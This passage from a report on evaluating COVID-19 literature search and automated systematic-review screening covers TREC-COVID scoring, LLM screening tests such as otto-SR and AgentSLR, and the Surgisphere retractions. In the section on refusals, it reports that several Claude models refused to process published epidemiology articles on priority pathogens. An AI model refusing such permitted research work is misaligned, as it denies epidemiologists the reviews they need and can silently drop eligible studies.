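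Now suppose that the paper in second place has no label because no team in the pool ranked it highly. The standard method counts it as irrelevant, so the score is still 0.89. If the evaluator instead deletes unlabelled papers and moves the others up, the score for the same search results rises to 0.97. If an assessor reads the paper and finds it fully relevant, the same results score 0.99.

Bpref (binary preference) avoids this problem by ignoring unlabelled papers. It measures how often a system ranks known relevant papers above known irrelevant ones:

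Bpref = (1 / R) × sum over retrieved relevant papers of (1 − n / R)

Here R is the number of papers labelled relevant, and n is the number of papers labelled irrelevant that rank above a given relevant paper, up to R. In the example, R is 3. The paper in first place contributes 1, and the other two relevant papers contribute ⅔ each because one irrelevant paper ranks above them, so Bpref is 0.78. If the paper in second place had no label, Bpref would be 1.

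### What the systems achieved

In Round 1, the systems together found relevant papers on every topic. On eight of the 30 topics, at least one of the 143 runs filled its first ten places with fully relevant papers. This is impressive for systems built within weeks, but it reflects only the best run on each topic. A doctor would have been using one engine, without knowing which was best for the question.

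The table shows the run with the highest nDCG in each round, excluding manual runs. In the last two rounds, the organisers had enough labels to score the first 20 results.

| Round | Team | Type | Precision | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sabir | Automatic | 0.78 (first 5) | 0.61 (first 10) |
| 2 | CMT | Feedback | 0.76 (first 5) | 0.68 (first 10) |
| 3 | covidex | Feedback | 0.86 (first 5) | 0.77 (first 10) |
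| 4 | unique_ptr | Feedback | 0.82 (first 20) | 0.78 (first 20) |
| 5 | unique_ptr | Feedback | 0.88 (first 20) | 0.85 (first 20) |

Scores from different rounds are not strictly comparable because the papers, topics and measures changed. The median score on a topic also tended to rise over the rounds, which Roberts and colleagues suggest may be partly because weaker teams dropped out. The number of teams fell from 56 in Round 1 to 28 in Round 5.

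The winning system in Round 1 used no machine learning and no biomedical knowledge. From Round 2 on, feedback runs led, and their advantage grew. Two automatic runs were among the top ten in Round 2 and none in Round 3. In Round 5, the best automatic run came 33rd, although teams had submitted 49 automatic runs, including several from the teams with the best feedback runs.

The best systems of July 2020 were trained on tens of thousands of expert labels, many of them for the same topics used in the test. An engine launched in the first weeks of a new outbreak would have no such labels, so the automatic runs of Round 1 are a better guide to its likely performance. Roberts and colleagues doubt that organisers could again rely on the same mixture of volunteers, displaced students and emergency funding, and suggest recruiting a crowd of people with biomedical expertise.

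### CO-Search in first place and in twenty-first

The results for Salesforce's CO-Search show how much an evaluation can depend on the treatment of unlabelled papers. Esteva and colleagues published two sets of results for Round 1. In one, they used only labelled papers and compared CO-Search with other automatic systems. In the other, they included all papers, counted the unlabelled ones as irrelevant, and compared CO-Search with every system.

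| Measure | Labelled papers, 102 automatic systems | All papers, all 144 systems |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.72 (1st) | 0.54 (21st) |
| P@10 | 0.79 (1st) | 0.56 (21st) |
| Bpref | 0.52 (1st) | 0.52 (3rd) |

The columns differ in how they treat unlabelled papers and in which systems they compare. Bpref ignores unlabelled papers in both cases, so only the change in competitors can affect CO-Search's rank on that measure. Adding the manual systems moved it down only two places, so its larger fall on nDCG@10 must come mainly from the unlabelled papers. Five other teams had automatic runs with official scores between 0.57 and 0.61, so CO-Search, at 0.54, would not have come first even among automatic systems.

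In Round 1, assessors had labelled an average of only 66% of CO-Search's first ten papers. Its true P@10 was therefore between 0.56, if every unlabelled paper was irrelevant, and 0.90, if every one was relevant. The figure of 0.79 is within that range but may be too high, because papers that other systems also rank highly are more likely to be relevant and to be labelled. The figure of 0.56 is probably too low, because some unlabelled papers were certainly relevant. In Round 2, assessors had labelled 94% of CO-Search's first ten papers, and the two methods gave similar results. CO-Search's nDCG@10 was 0.72 on labelled papers and 0.70 on all papers, and it ranked first in both comparisons.

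These scores also seem to come from a version that Salesforce finished after the round. NIST received 143 runs in Round 1, one fewer than the 144 systems in the developers' comparison. Two of the official runs are marked SFDC, a common abbreviation for Salesforce, and both finished near the bottom on P@5 and nDCG@10. If these were early versions of CO-Search, the developers improved it greatly in the following weeks, when the Round 1 labels were already public. Scores achieved with the labels available are weaker evidence than scores from runs submitted before their release.

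### Google's and Amazon's engines

Google and Amazon also launched search engines for CORD-19, which probably had far more users than the academic systems. Neither company entered its public engine in TREC-COVID, although Google researchers entered a different system under the team name unique_ptr. In *An Evaluation of Two Commercial Deep Learning-Based Information Retrieval Systems*, Soni and Roberts (2020) tested both engines in the first week of May 2020 with the 30 topics from Round 1. Roberts also co-organised TREC-COVID.

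A direct comparison would have been unfair to the companies. Their engines may have searched a newer release of CORD-19, and many of the papers they found had no labels because their results had not been part of the pool used for labeling. Soni and Roberts therefore removed papers that were missing from the April release and had two TREC-COVID assessors label another 141. They also cut all the systems' lists to the same length for each topic, about 43 papers on average. Both commercial engines scored much lower without these corrections.

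| System | P@5 | nDCG@10 | Bpref |
|---|---|---|---|
| sabir, best TREC-COVID run | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.135 |
| Four other TREC-COVID runs | 0.63–0.67 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.115–0.130 |
| Amazon, question and narrative | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.106 |
| Amazon, question only | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.105 |
| Google, question and narrative | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.105 |
| Google, question only | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.107 |

The sabir run beat both companies' systems on every measure. For this run, the team had carefully adapted a version of SMART, a search system whose documentation dates from 1985, to the data fields in CORD-19. Soni and Roberts conclude that deploying advanced methods without data from the event itself may be dangerous, and that a simple system may be the best choice at first.

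Their results are more favorable to Amazon than this conclusion suggests. With the full narrative, Amazon's engine had a higher P@5 and a slightly higher nDCG@10 than the four other TREC-COVID runs. It did worse on Bpref, but Soni and Roberts had chosen those runs for their high Bpref scores. With only 30 topics, some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

Amazon's own evaluation put its engine first. Bhatia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *AWS CORD-19 Search*, collected results from the Amazon, Google and Covidex websites on 15 June 2020 and scored them on 40 topics, using 33,064 labels from the first three rounds. These are the results when they entered each topic as a question:

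| Engine | First result relevant | P@5 | nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Google | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Covidex | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

With keywords, Amazon's lead was smaller. Google's first result was relevant more often (0.58 against 0.53), and the two engines tied on P@5.

The evaluations differ mainly in the competitors they include. In both, Amazon's engine was better than Google's at returning relevant papers near the top. Amazon came first in its own test because that test left out sabir and the other TREC-COVID runs. The dates, topics and labels also differ. Bhatia and colleagues describe no extra labelling for this part of their evaluation, so unlabelled papers probably counted as irrelevant, which could have lowered the score of any of the three engines.

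The result for Covidex is surprising, because a run from the Covidex team had the highest nDCG in Round 3, with a P@5 of 0.86. But that was a feedback run, trained on labels from earlier rounds and scored under different rules, and the public website may not have used the same settings. A TREC-COVID score applies only to the run that was tested, so before relying on it, a hospital would need to know whether the site its doctors use is running the same system.

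Bhatia and colleagues also checked whether the engines returned the same papers when the wording changed. For Amazon's engine, only 16% of the top ten papers for a question were also in the top ten for keywords on the same topic. The overlap was 14% for Google and 2% for Covidex. Two doctors with the same problem could therefore have seen mostly different evidence because one typed a question and the other typed keywords. Average relevance scores do not show this difference, since both sets of papers may be on topic.

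In another part of the evaluation, Amazon's annotators judged the text each engine highlighted as an answer, without knowing which engine had produced it. The highlighted text in the first result answered nine of the 27 questions for Amazon, eight for Google and four for Covidex. When asked about the incubation period of "the virus", without naming it, Covidex returned a 2004 article about a different virus.

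Amazon's chosen examples show a different weakness. When asked when the amount of virus in saliva is highest, its engine returned an article about elective procedures and aesthetic surgery. The highlighted passage reports that the highest load is "assumed to be the day before symptoms appear". Most relevance tests would probably count this as a success because it answers the question, even though it gives a doctor only an assumption from a surgery paper and no measurement of the virus.

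### What the assessors did not judge

TREC-COVID's labels have the same limitation. A paper must answer the question to count as relevant, but the definition sets no conditions on study design, sample size, peer review or retraction. The organisers' list of lessons learned covers the supply of assessors, the shortage of labels, overly broad topics, changes in the collection and the need for user studies, but does not mention the lack of such conditions.

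Given how the assessors worked, they are unlikely to have checked the papers' quality implicitly. They assessed 50 papers an hour, or one every 72 seconds, and did not have to read each one to the end. They could often see whether a document was a preprint, because the screen showed a paper's versions under separate tabs, but they could not record this with the three labels.

Study quality could still have affected some judgments indirectly. The remdesivir narrative specified outcomes in patients, so an assessor could reject a laboratory study as off topic. Assessors also followed the news, and some told the organisers they might have judged earlier papers differently given what they had since learned. Voorhees and colleagues did not ask them to revise old labels for that reason.

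Assessors looked again at papers whose text had changed. Between the April and May releases of CORD-19 used in the first two rounds, 1,041 papers changed, and 284 gained an abstract or full text that had been missing. A withdrawn or retracted paper could also disappear from CORD-19, in which case the organisers deleted its label, but a retracted paper that stayed in the collection could still be labelled "relevant".

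The effect is clearest for treatments. Assessors labelled 543 papers on hydroxychloroquine as fully relevant. Papers could receive that label whether or not they reported a benefit, and whatever their methods. For dexamethasone, 91 papers were fully relevant, and a search engine could fill its first ten places with any ten of them and score a perfect nDCG@10 of 1. If it chose the ten at random, any particular paper, such as the report of the major trial, would have an 11% chance of being included. In the earlier calculation, the papers in first and fourth place could be an uncontrolled case series and a large randomised trial, and swapping them would leave the score at 0.89.

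A doctor can infer from a high score that an engine tends to put papers about the question near the top, which saves time. In Round 5, an average of between 17 and 18 of the best run's first 20 papers were relevant, even after the organisers had removed those already judged. But a high score gives the doctor no reason to assume that the first paper is stronger than the tenth, or that the list includes the study that should settle the question. A low score is more informative, because an engine that cannot find papers on the subject cannot reliably find the good ones either.

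### Reusing the collection and judging more than relevance

NIST still offers the competition's final labels for download as TREC-COVID Complete, which developers can use to score new systems on the collection of 16 July 2020. Roberts and colleagues also describe versions that keep the rounds separate, so that researchers can test how a system performs at different stages of a pandemic or how much it gains from earlier labels. These versions are more useful for emergency preparedness than the complete version, which uses a fixed set of papers.

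A high score for a 2026 system on TREC-COVID Complete needs careful interpretation. The papers in the collection predate the completion of any large COVID-19 vaccine trial. The questions and labels have been public since 2020, so a recent language model may have been trained on them. A new system may also find relevant papers that none of the 2020 teams ranked highly, and the standard measures would count these as mistakes. Larger collections do not necessarily solve this problem. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too Many Relevants*, report that pooling failed to produce a reliable collection in a 2021 TREC evaluation with many more documents, because assessors ran out of time before finding an adequate sample of the relevant ones.

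In other tests, assessors have judged more than relevance. TREC (2020) issued guidelines in August 2020 for a separate evaluation, the Health Misinformation Track, with questions about whether a given treatment can cure, prevent or worsen COVID-19. Assessors recorded whether a document was useful, whether it answered yes or no, and how credible it was. The track later moved to general medical questions. TREC (2021) again had assessors judge credibility and whether the document supported the treatment or advised against it, while TREC (2022) had them label each document's usefulness and answer, then choose between the useful ones.

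Labels like these let an evaluator penalise an engine for ranking a wrong answer highly, which is impossible with TREC-COVID's labels. However, such labels are not an appraisal of medical studies. The 2021 collection consisted of web pages, and a web page can be presented credibly while relying on a poorly designed trial.

Liu and colleagues' July 2026 comparison of chatbots with Cochrane reviews comes closer to testing the ability to judge evidence, because it did not count a paper on the right subject as correct if the study design was unsuitable. But the test requires a finished review, which usually does not exist in the first weeks of an epidemic, when doctors are already using the search engines.

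## Tests of automated screening for systematic reviews

A systematic review takes more than a year on average. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 61 and 67 weeks. Reviewers include only about 3% of the records their searches return, and usually two people read every title and abstract, because one person alone misses some eligible studies. If software could do this reading, more reviews would be finished while doctors still needed them. Tests suggest that good systems can now do much of it accurately, provided someone has already found the right records.

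### How a program screens a record

Cochrane's classifier works from the words and short phrases in a title and abstract. In training, it gives a positive weight to phrases that are more common in eligible records and a negative weight to phrases that are more common in rejected ones. It then scores a new record by adding up the weights and converting the sum to a number between 0 and 100:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

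Here each x is the count of one phrase, w is the weight of that phrase, and b is a constant. The classifier learns the eligibility criteria only indirectly, from past decisions, so it needs thousands of records that people have already sorted.

A large language model does not need these examples. The team gives it the criteria in plain language with the title and abstract, and it returns a decision, often with a reason. This is a great advantage in the first weeks of an outbreak, but if the model returns only a yes or no, the team can't adjust how strict the screening is. Some researchers therefore ask for a numerical rating. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B rate each record so that a team could set the minimum rating a record needs to pass.

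### Setting the cut-off

Shemilt and colleagues set the cut-off for Cochrane's classifier with 16,123 records that people had screened between 19 October and 2 December 2020, just after the period that the training data covered. Of these records, 6,005 were eligible. A cut-off of 7 kept more than 99% of them, as Cochrane requires. The published counts also show what higher cut-offs would have done:

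| Cut-off score | Records discarded | Eligible records lost | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4,686 (29%) | 55 | 99.1% |
| 10 | 5,690 (35%) | 91 | 98.5% |
| 20 | 7,555 (47%) | 220 | 96.3% |
| 50 | 9,959 (62%) | 797 | 86.7% |

As the cut-off rises, the classifier loses more eligible records for the screening work it saves. Up to a score of 7, it discards 85 records for each eligible one it loses. Between 7 and 20, it discards only 17 for each one lost. A cut-off of 50, which keeps the records that are more likely than not to be eligible, would have lost more than one eligible record in eight.

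### What a missed study can do to a review

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. A screening program keeps 95% of the eligible records (its recall) and rejects 90% of the ineligible ones (its specificity). It therefore keeps 95 eligible records and 990 of the 9,900 ineligible ones, which leaves the team 1,085 records to read instead of 10,000. The 8,915 records it rejects include 5 that are eligible.

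Like users of Cochrane's register, readers of the finished review can't see this loss. Even if the review reports the 8,915 rejections, readers can't tell which 5 were mistakes. They can criticise a poor study that the reviewers included, but they have no reason to look for a good one that is missing.

The harm from losing 5 studies out of 100 depends on which ones they are. Suppose three trials of a drug report deaths, and a review gives them equal weight. Reviewers usually combine such results as logarithms of the risk ratio, which is the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it. The three values are −0.4, −0.3 and +0.1, so two trials favour the drug and one slightly favours doing without it.

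The average log risk ratio across all three trials is (−0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 = −0.2, which gives a combined risk ratio of e^−0.2, or 0.82. Leaving out the third trial changes the average to −0.35 and the risk ratio to 0.70, so the apparent reduction in deaths grows from 18% to 30%.

The missing trial can also make an uncertain result look settled. If each trial has a standard error of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for all three trials combined is 0.65 to 1.03, so the drug might do nothing. Without the missing trial, the interval is 0.53 to 0.93, and a reader would probably conclude that the drug works.

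If the program missed studies at random, it would have a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of missing at least one of these three trials. But a program is more likely to miss records that are short, unusual or unlike its training data, and an epidemic produces many such records.

### Which studies the Cochrane classifier missed

In the Cochrane test of January 2021, Shemilt and colleagues examined all 25 eligible records that the classifier discarded. Only two were interventional studies. One concerned a randomised trial but did not report its results, and the other described a mindfulness programme for students during the pandemic. Most of the rest were observational studies of the pandemic's wider effects on health services or particular groups. Losing these records would not have changed any estimate of how well a COVID-19 treatment works.

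Twelve of the 25 eligible records that the classifier missed had a title but no abstract, although four of the twelve were only corrections or replies to studies already in the register. The test included 285 eligible records without an abstract, so the classifier missed 4.2% of those, compared with 0.6% of eligible records with one. Doctors often report the first cases of a disease in short letters without abstracts, so a register that relied on such a classifier from the start might miss a larger share of the earliest evidence than its overall miss rate suggests.

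Overall recall was so close to Cochrane's 99% requirement that the shortfall could be due to chance. Reaching that recall meant accepting low specificity, with the classifier discarding only 46% of the ineligible records, compared with 90% in the worked example. The reported saving also counts the 25 records the classifier should have kept, but the saving in practice was similar, at 20–25%.

This test is easier to trust than many later ones because its training, calibration and test records came from three successive periods, so the classifier was tested on newer papers, as it would be in real use. Shemilt and colleagues recommend repeating the training, calibration and testing periodically as the literature changes. The main weakness is that the classifier was scored against the decisions of Cochrane's own screeners and volunteers. If they had wrongly rejected a study, the test would have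 counted the classifier as correct for rejecting it too.

### Leaving doubtful papers to people

A classifier can also pass on the records it is least sure about. Knafou, Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble of deep learning language models to support the creation of living*, systematic reviews, trained five small language models to sort 6,365 COVID-19 papers from 2020 by publication type. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

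F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The models' F1 for recognising original research was 93% when they had to sort every paper. It rose to as much as 97% when the researchers accepted only unanimous decisions, but those covered only 80% of the papers, so people would have to sort the other 20%.

This approach is promising for living reviews, but the test provides little evidence of how well it finds trials. Only 40 of the 6,365 papers were trials, so the models could have missed every one without much effect on the average. On the full set of 22 publication types, F1 was 70%. The training and test papers also came from the same snapshot of the literature, so the test did not measure how well the models would perform on later papers.

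### Language models compared with human screeners

The strongest result for current language models comes from otto-SR, a workflow for screening papers and extracting their data. Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, presented in May 2026, reports that otto-SR achieved 96.7% recall and 97.9% specificity on 32,357 records from five reviews, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. According to the University of British Columbia's wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both models from 2025.

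Cao's team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It processed 146,276 records in two days and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The combined result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. These changes suggest that the invented three-trial example is realistic. The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that two people checked the software's output before the team combined the results, so this part of the test does not show what otto-SR would have concluded alone.

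Models also scored highly in two other studies. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 790 records from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after a heart attack. In batches of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro found every eligible record and GPT-5 found 97%. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on papers from three materials science topics. Seven had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) above 0.90 on all three. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol could screen 10,000 records in under four minutes for $41, while a person would need about 83 hours.

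Results with smaller or older models are less consistent. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports 12,360 runs with Llama and Mistral models and 515 prompts. Average recall was 83.6%, but average specificity was only 36.6%. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* covers five review projects. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every project, while Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%.

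The table applies several of these results to the search with 10,000 records and 100 eligible studies. It assumes that recall and specificity would stay the same, although they vary with the topic.

| Screener | Records left to read | Eligible studies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane classifier, January 2021 | 5,431 | 1 |
| otto-SR | 305 | 3 |
| Researchers in the otto-SR test | 270 | 18 |
| GPT-5, batches of 100 | 295 | 3 |
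| Gemini 2.5 Pro, batches of 100 | 595 | 0 |
| Llama and Mistral, average over all prompts | 6,360 | 16 |
| One human reviewer, as cited by Aigner and colleagues | 2,165 | 14 |

A program that misses 3 studies in 100 should be compared with human reviewers, who also miss studies. Human screeners also did worse than the best model in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, which tested an earlier generation of models on Cochrane reviews. On a development set of 800 records, the highest human recall was 77.5%, while at least one combination of model and prompt found every eligible record. However, two human reviewers together should miss fewer studies than one, so a program that outperforms one reviewer may not be able to replace both.

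The test itself can also inflate scores. Fagerberg and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen the Cochrane review in training. They also had people recheck records when one of the two leading models contradicted the original label in all ten runs, and reclassified five as ineligible. This probably corrected some errors, but it could only move the labels closer to the models' answers. The Llama and Mistral test used reviews published after the models' training data ended and deliberately included many poor prompts, which may partly explain its lower scores.

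Seemingly minor settings, such as batch size, can also affect results. GPT-5 mini found 99% of the eligible records in batches of 100, 88% in batches of 200 and 48% in batches of 400. It still returned a correctly formatted table in batches of 400, so a team that didn't check the decisions might not have noticed the missed records. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies of such systems rarely describe safeguards that a reader can verify.

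### AgentSLR and the literature on dangerous pathogens

Most of these tests used clinical reviews, whose questions are often about treatments. Early in an outbreak, health authorities also need to know how fast a disease spreads, how long it incubates and how many patients it kills. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes AgentSLR, a test built around these questions. Its developers, at the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and elsewhere, used 16,248 articles that epidemiologists had labelled for reviews of seven pathogens: Marburg, Ebola, Lassa, SARS, Zika, MERS and Nipah.

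AgentSLR tested GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model screened abstracts and then full texts, then extracted data. Kimi K2.5 had the best F1 on abstracts (0.77), and gpt-oss-120b had the best on full texts (0.87). Each score is the average of the F1 for included articles and the F1 for excluded articles.

The 0.87 needs a qualification, because people had already screened the abstracts. The developers tried three arrangements with gpt-oss-120b:

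| Who screens | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model screens abstracts, then full texts | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| People screen abstracts, then model screens full texts | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Model screens all full texts directly | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The fully automatic version lost 19% of the eligible articles, many times the share lost by Cochrane's classifier. This is probably because eligible articles had to contain usable numbers, which an abstract may not mention. Skipping the abstract stage recovered many of the lost articles, but it more than doubled the running time and raised the cost of converting the papers to text from $37 to $303. For a health agency in an emergency, the extra studies would usually be worth the added time and money.

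Extraction was harder than screening. An article might give five estimates of the death rate, for different countries and age groups, and the model had to record each number with the right context. The software paired the model's entries with the experts' entries by similarity, then compared them field by field. No model had an average F1 above 0.67 across the three kinds of data. For disease parameters, such as the incubation period, the best score was 0.59.

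Six epidemiologists also checked a sample of gpt-oss-120b's output. Only 40% of the transmission models, 61% of the outbreaks and 66% of the parameters it identified were relevant. When it correctly identified relevant data, 77% to 83% of the details were accurate. It sometimes failed to distinguish an article's new findings from earlier work the article cited, so a review could count the same estimate more than once.

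The developers conclude that these models are not reliable enough to use without supervision, but could save experts a great deal of work. With gpt-oss-120b, the workflow took 20 hours per pathogen, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human labour. Paying more did not reliably improve the results. GPT-5.2 cost $1,348 per pathogen and gpt-oss-120b cost $14, but their average F1 scores were nearly the same.

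### Refusals and closed papers

AgentSLR also reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every other Claude model tested above version 4.0 refused to process the articles. It attributes the refusals to safety filters that react to epidemiological terms because such terms can signal dangerous intent. The topic is probably the cause, since Li and colleagues got good screening results on materials science from Claude Opus 4.8, a later model.

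In this test, the filters blocked published articles that epidemiologists needed for reviews of diseases on the World Health Organization's priority list. There is a reasonable case for such filters, because some knowledge about dangerous pathogens could help someone cause an outbreak. A team that plans to use a model for screening should test it on papers about these pathogens before an emergency, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or its filters. It should also make sure that its software sends refused papers to a person, because software that treats a missing answer as a rejection will leave relevant studies out of the review.

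Limited access to full texts also restricts automated screening. AgentSLR could download only papers with open full text, so its 16,248 articles are 27% of the 60,233 records in the epidemiologists' collection. The developers obtained another 1,004 closed papers by hand and found broadly similar performance, so closed papers are probably no harder for the models to assess. But the automatic workflow would still miss any study it couldn't download. If 27% of the eligible studies were open and the workflow kept 81% of those, it would find 22% of all the eligible studies.

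Buying access does not always solve the problem because, as Perri and colleagues point out, some publishers forbid sending licensed full texts to outside AI services. They avoided this restriction by running an open-weight model on their own computers, which also protects a team from changes to a provider's filters.

### Why AI-run searches do much worse

Screening can only find studies that a search has already returned, and the evidence on AI-run searches is much less encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), presented at the US National Academies on 1 May 2026, summarized 18 studies that compared 22 tools with search strategies developed by people. Median recall was 17% (range 0% to 97%), and median precision was 7%.

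These figures come from a living rapid review of AI tools for evidence synthesis, conducted under contract to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) names Gaelen Adam, of Brown University's Center for Evidence Synthesis in Health, as the review's leader. The review's latest search was in October 2025, so the median describes tools from before that date. Because the range is wide, the median is also a poor predictor of how any particular tool will perform. Chatbots averaged 39% in Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which is better but still far too low for a systematic review.

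The contrast with otto-SR's 96.7% arises partly because the two percentages have different denominators. Screening recall is the share of eligible studies in the records already found that the screener keeps, while search recall is the share of all known eligible studies that the search finds. If there are 100 eligible studies and an AI search finds 17, a screener with otto-SR's recall would keep 16 of them, for an overall recall of 16%. If an expert search found 95, the same screener would keep 92.

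Searching is also harder than screening. A screening program only has to decide whether each record it is given meets the criteria, while a search tool has to find a few dozen studies among tens of millions of records, most of which it never examines. Search errors also come in groups, since a query that omits one early name for a virus can miss every paper that uses only that name. The length of the answer can limit recall too, because a tool that lists 20 papers can't exceed 20% recall when 100 are eligible.

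*Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. In its experiment, a GPT model judged a month of PubMed records directly, without a standard search filter for randomised trials, and found all the trials. Adam's summary contains a similar contrast. Tools that identified a paper's study design had a median recall of 98%, because they too were given the records to judge.

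Other evaluations also advise against leaving the search to software. Canada's Drug Agency tested three tools, including Microsoft Copilot, in autumn 2024. *Evaluating automated or artificial intelligence search tools for evidence synthesis* (Featherstone, 2026) reports that they performed inconsistently, and the agency now uses such tools only for particular tasks. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* notes that language models can write a search query but can't yet retrieve studies reliably enough on their own. For now, the safest approach is for a librarian to build a broad search and a program to screen the results. Screening whole databases directly may eventually make the search unnecessary, at least for new records.

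### Deciding when to stop reading

Many teams use a program to rank the records instead of discarding some at the start. In active learning, reviewers label a few records, the program ranks the rest, and the reviewers read those at the top. The program then uses their decisions to update the ranking. Most eligible studies appear early, so after a while the reviewers find hardly any and need a stopping rule to decide whether they can safely leave the rest unread. Swab describes increasing acceptance of these tools and mentions guidance suggesting that automatic exclusion may be acceptable in rapid reviews.

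A simple rule is to stop after a fixed number of ineligible records in a row, such as 100, but this gives little assurance that few eligible records remain. If 1 in 100 of the next records is eligible, there is still a 37% chance that the next 100 contain none. The rule is especially weak when the program has ranked a group of unfamiliar studies near the bottom, as could have happened with the papers on virus mutations that Cochrane's classifier missed.

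Another approach is to estimate the number of eligible studies from a random sample and stop screening after finding, say, 95% of that number. But when eligible studies are rare, the estimate is rough. If a random sample of 1,000 records contains 10 eligible ones, the full set of 10,000 could plausibly contain about 50 to 180. The team might stop far too early, or keep looking for studies that don't exist.

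A better check is to read a random sample of the records that the team plans to leave. If N records remain and K of them are eligible, the chance that a sample of n contains none is approximately

(1 − n / N)^K

In the worked example, 8,915 records remained after screening. Suppose the team reads 300 of them at random and finds no eligible studies. If the remaining records included 87 eligible studies, the formula gives a chance of just over 5% that the sample would miss them all. The team has found 95 eligible studies, so its recall could still be as low as 95 / 182, or 52%.

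To be 95% confident that no more than five eligible studies remain, the team would have to read a sample of about 3,500 of the 8,915 remaining records and find no eligible studies. With the 1,085 records already read, the total would be about 4,585 of the original 10,000, so the program would still have saved the team more than half the reading. If the sample does contain an eligible study, the team should lower the cut-off and continue.

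Besides checking the sample, the team could run a study-design classifier over the discarded records and have someone read every probable trial, because losing a trial can change a treatment estimate so much. In a living review, the team can also rescore its old discards whenever it retrains the program. In May, for example, it could recover a study that it lost in March because the topic was new.

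## Retracted papers and changing preprints in search results

Teams that maintain living reviews sometimes have to remove studies, because journals retract papers and authors revise or withdraw preprints. Search tools also have to account for these changes, but they rank a paper by its text, which usually stays the same after a retraction. Two cases from the COVID-19 pandemic show the harm flawed papers can do while they remain in circulation, though neither is evidence that a search tool caused harm.

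### The Surgisphere papers

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, two malaria drugs that several countries had allowed hospitals to give to COVID-19 patients. The data came from Surgisphere, a US company that claimed to hold patient records from hospitals around the world. The BMJ reported that the study covered 96,032 patients, including 14,888 who had received one of the drugs. The study linked the drugs to lower survival and dangerous heart rhythms.

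Health authorities reacted within days. The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial, which had enrolled nearly 3,500 patients, paused its hydroxychloroquine arm on 23 May, according to *COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020). A WHO spokesman attributed the pause to the Lancet study and "other factors", according to briefing notes from the United Nations Office at Geneva (UNOG, 2020). France, Italy and Australia stopped enrolling patients in trials of the drug, withdrew permission to use it outside trials, or both. The UK regulator paused enrolment in COPCOV, which was testing whether lower doses could prevent the disease.

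RECOVERY, a large British trial in hospital patients, continued. Its data monitoring committee examined the trial's own results within two days and saw no reason to suspend enrolment. On 5 June, after another committee review, the investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths in hospital patients, and closed that arm. The Lancet paper therefore probably did not deprive these patients of an effective drug. But it delayed other trials, including trials of prevention, a question RECOVERY could not settle.

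Outside researchers soon doubted the data, and 120 of them signed a letter to *The Lancet* on 28 May. On 2 June, the journal issued an expression of concern, a formal warning that a paper may be unreliable. The next day, the WHO announced that the hydroxychloroquine arm would resume, according to a transcript published by Rev (2020). *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, and about an hour later the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted an earlier paper that also used Surgisphere data. Health Policy Watch's *The Lancet retracts hydroxychloroquine paper that prompted WHO* quotes three of the Lancet authors, who said they could no longer vouch for the data after an attempted independent review failed.

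The paper was retracted thirteen days after publication, which is very fast, but the Solidarity trial had already paused one day after publication. The retraction did not immediately undo the damage. A day later, MORU (2020), the tropical medicine research unit in Bangkok that ran COPCOV, complained that it still had no permission to restart the trial.

Surgisphere data had also appeared in an April 2020 preprint about ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* gives the preprint's first results as death rates of 0.7% with the drug and 18.6% without it. People viewed the preprint nearly 90,000 times in two months, and the Peruvian government used it in its case for recommending ivermectin, according to Lurie in *Beyond the Curve*. Peru withdrew the recommendation after the authors withdrew the preprint.

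### The ivermectin preprint by Elgazzar and colleagues

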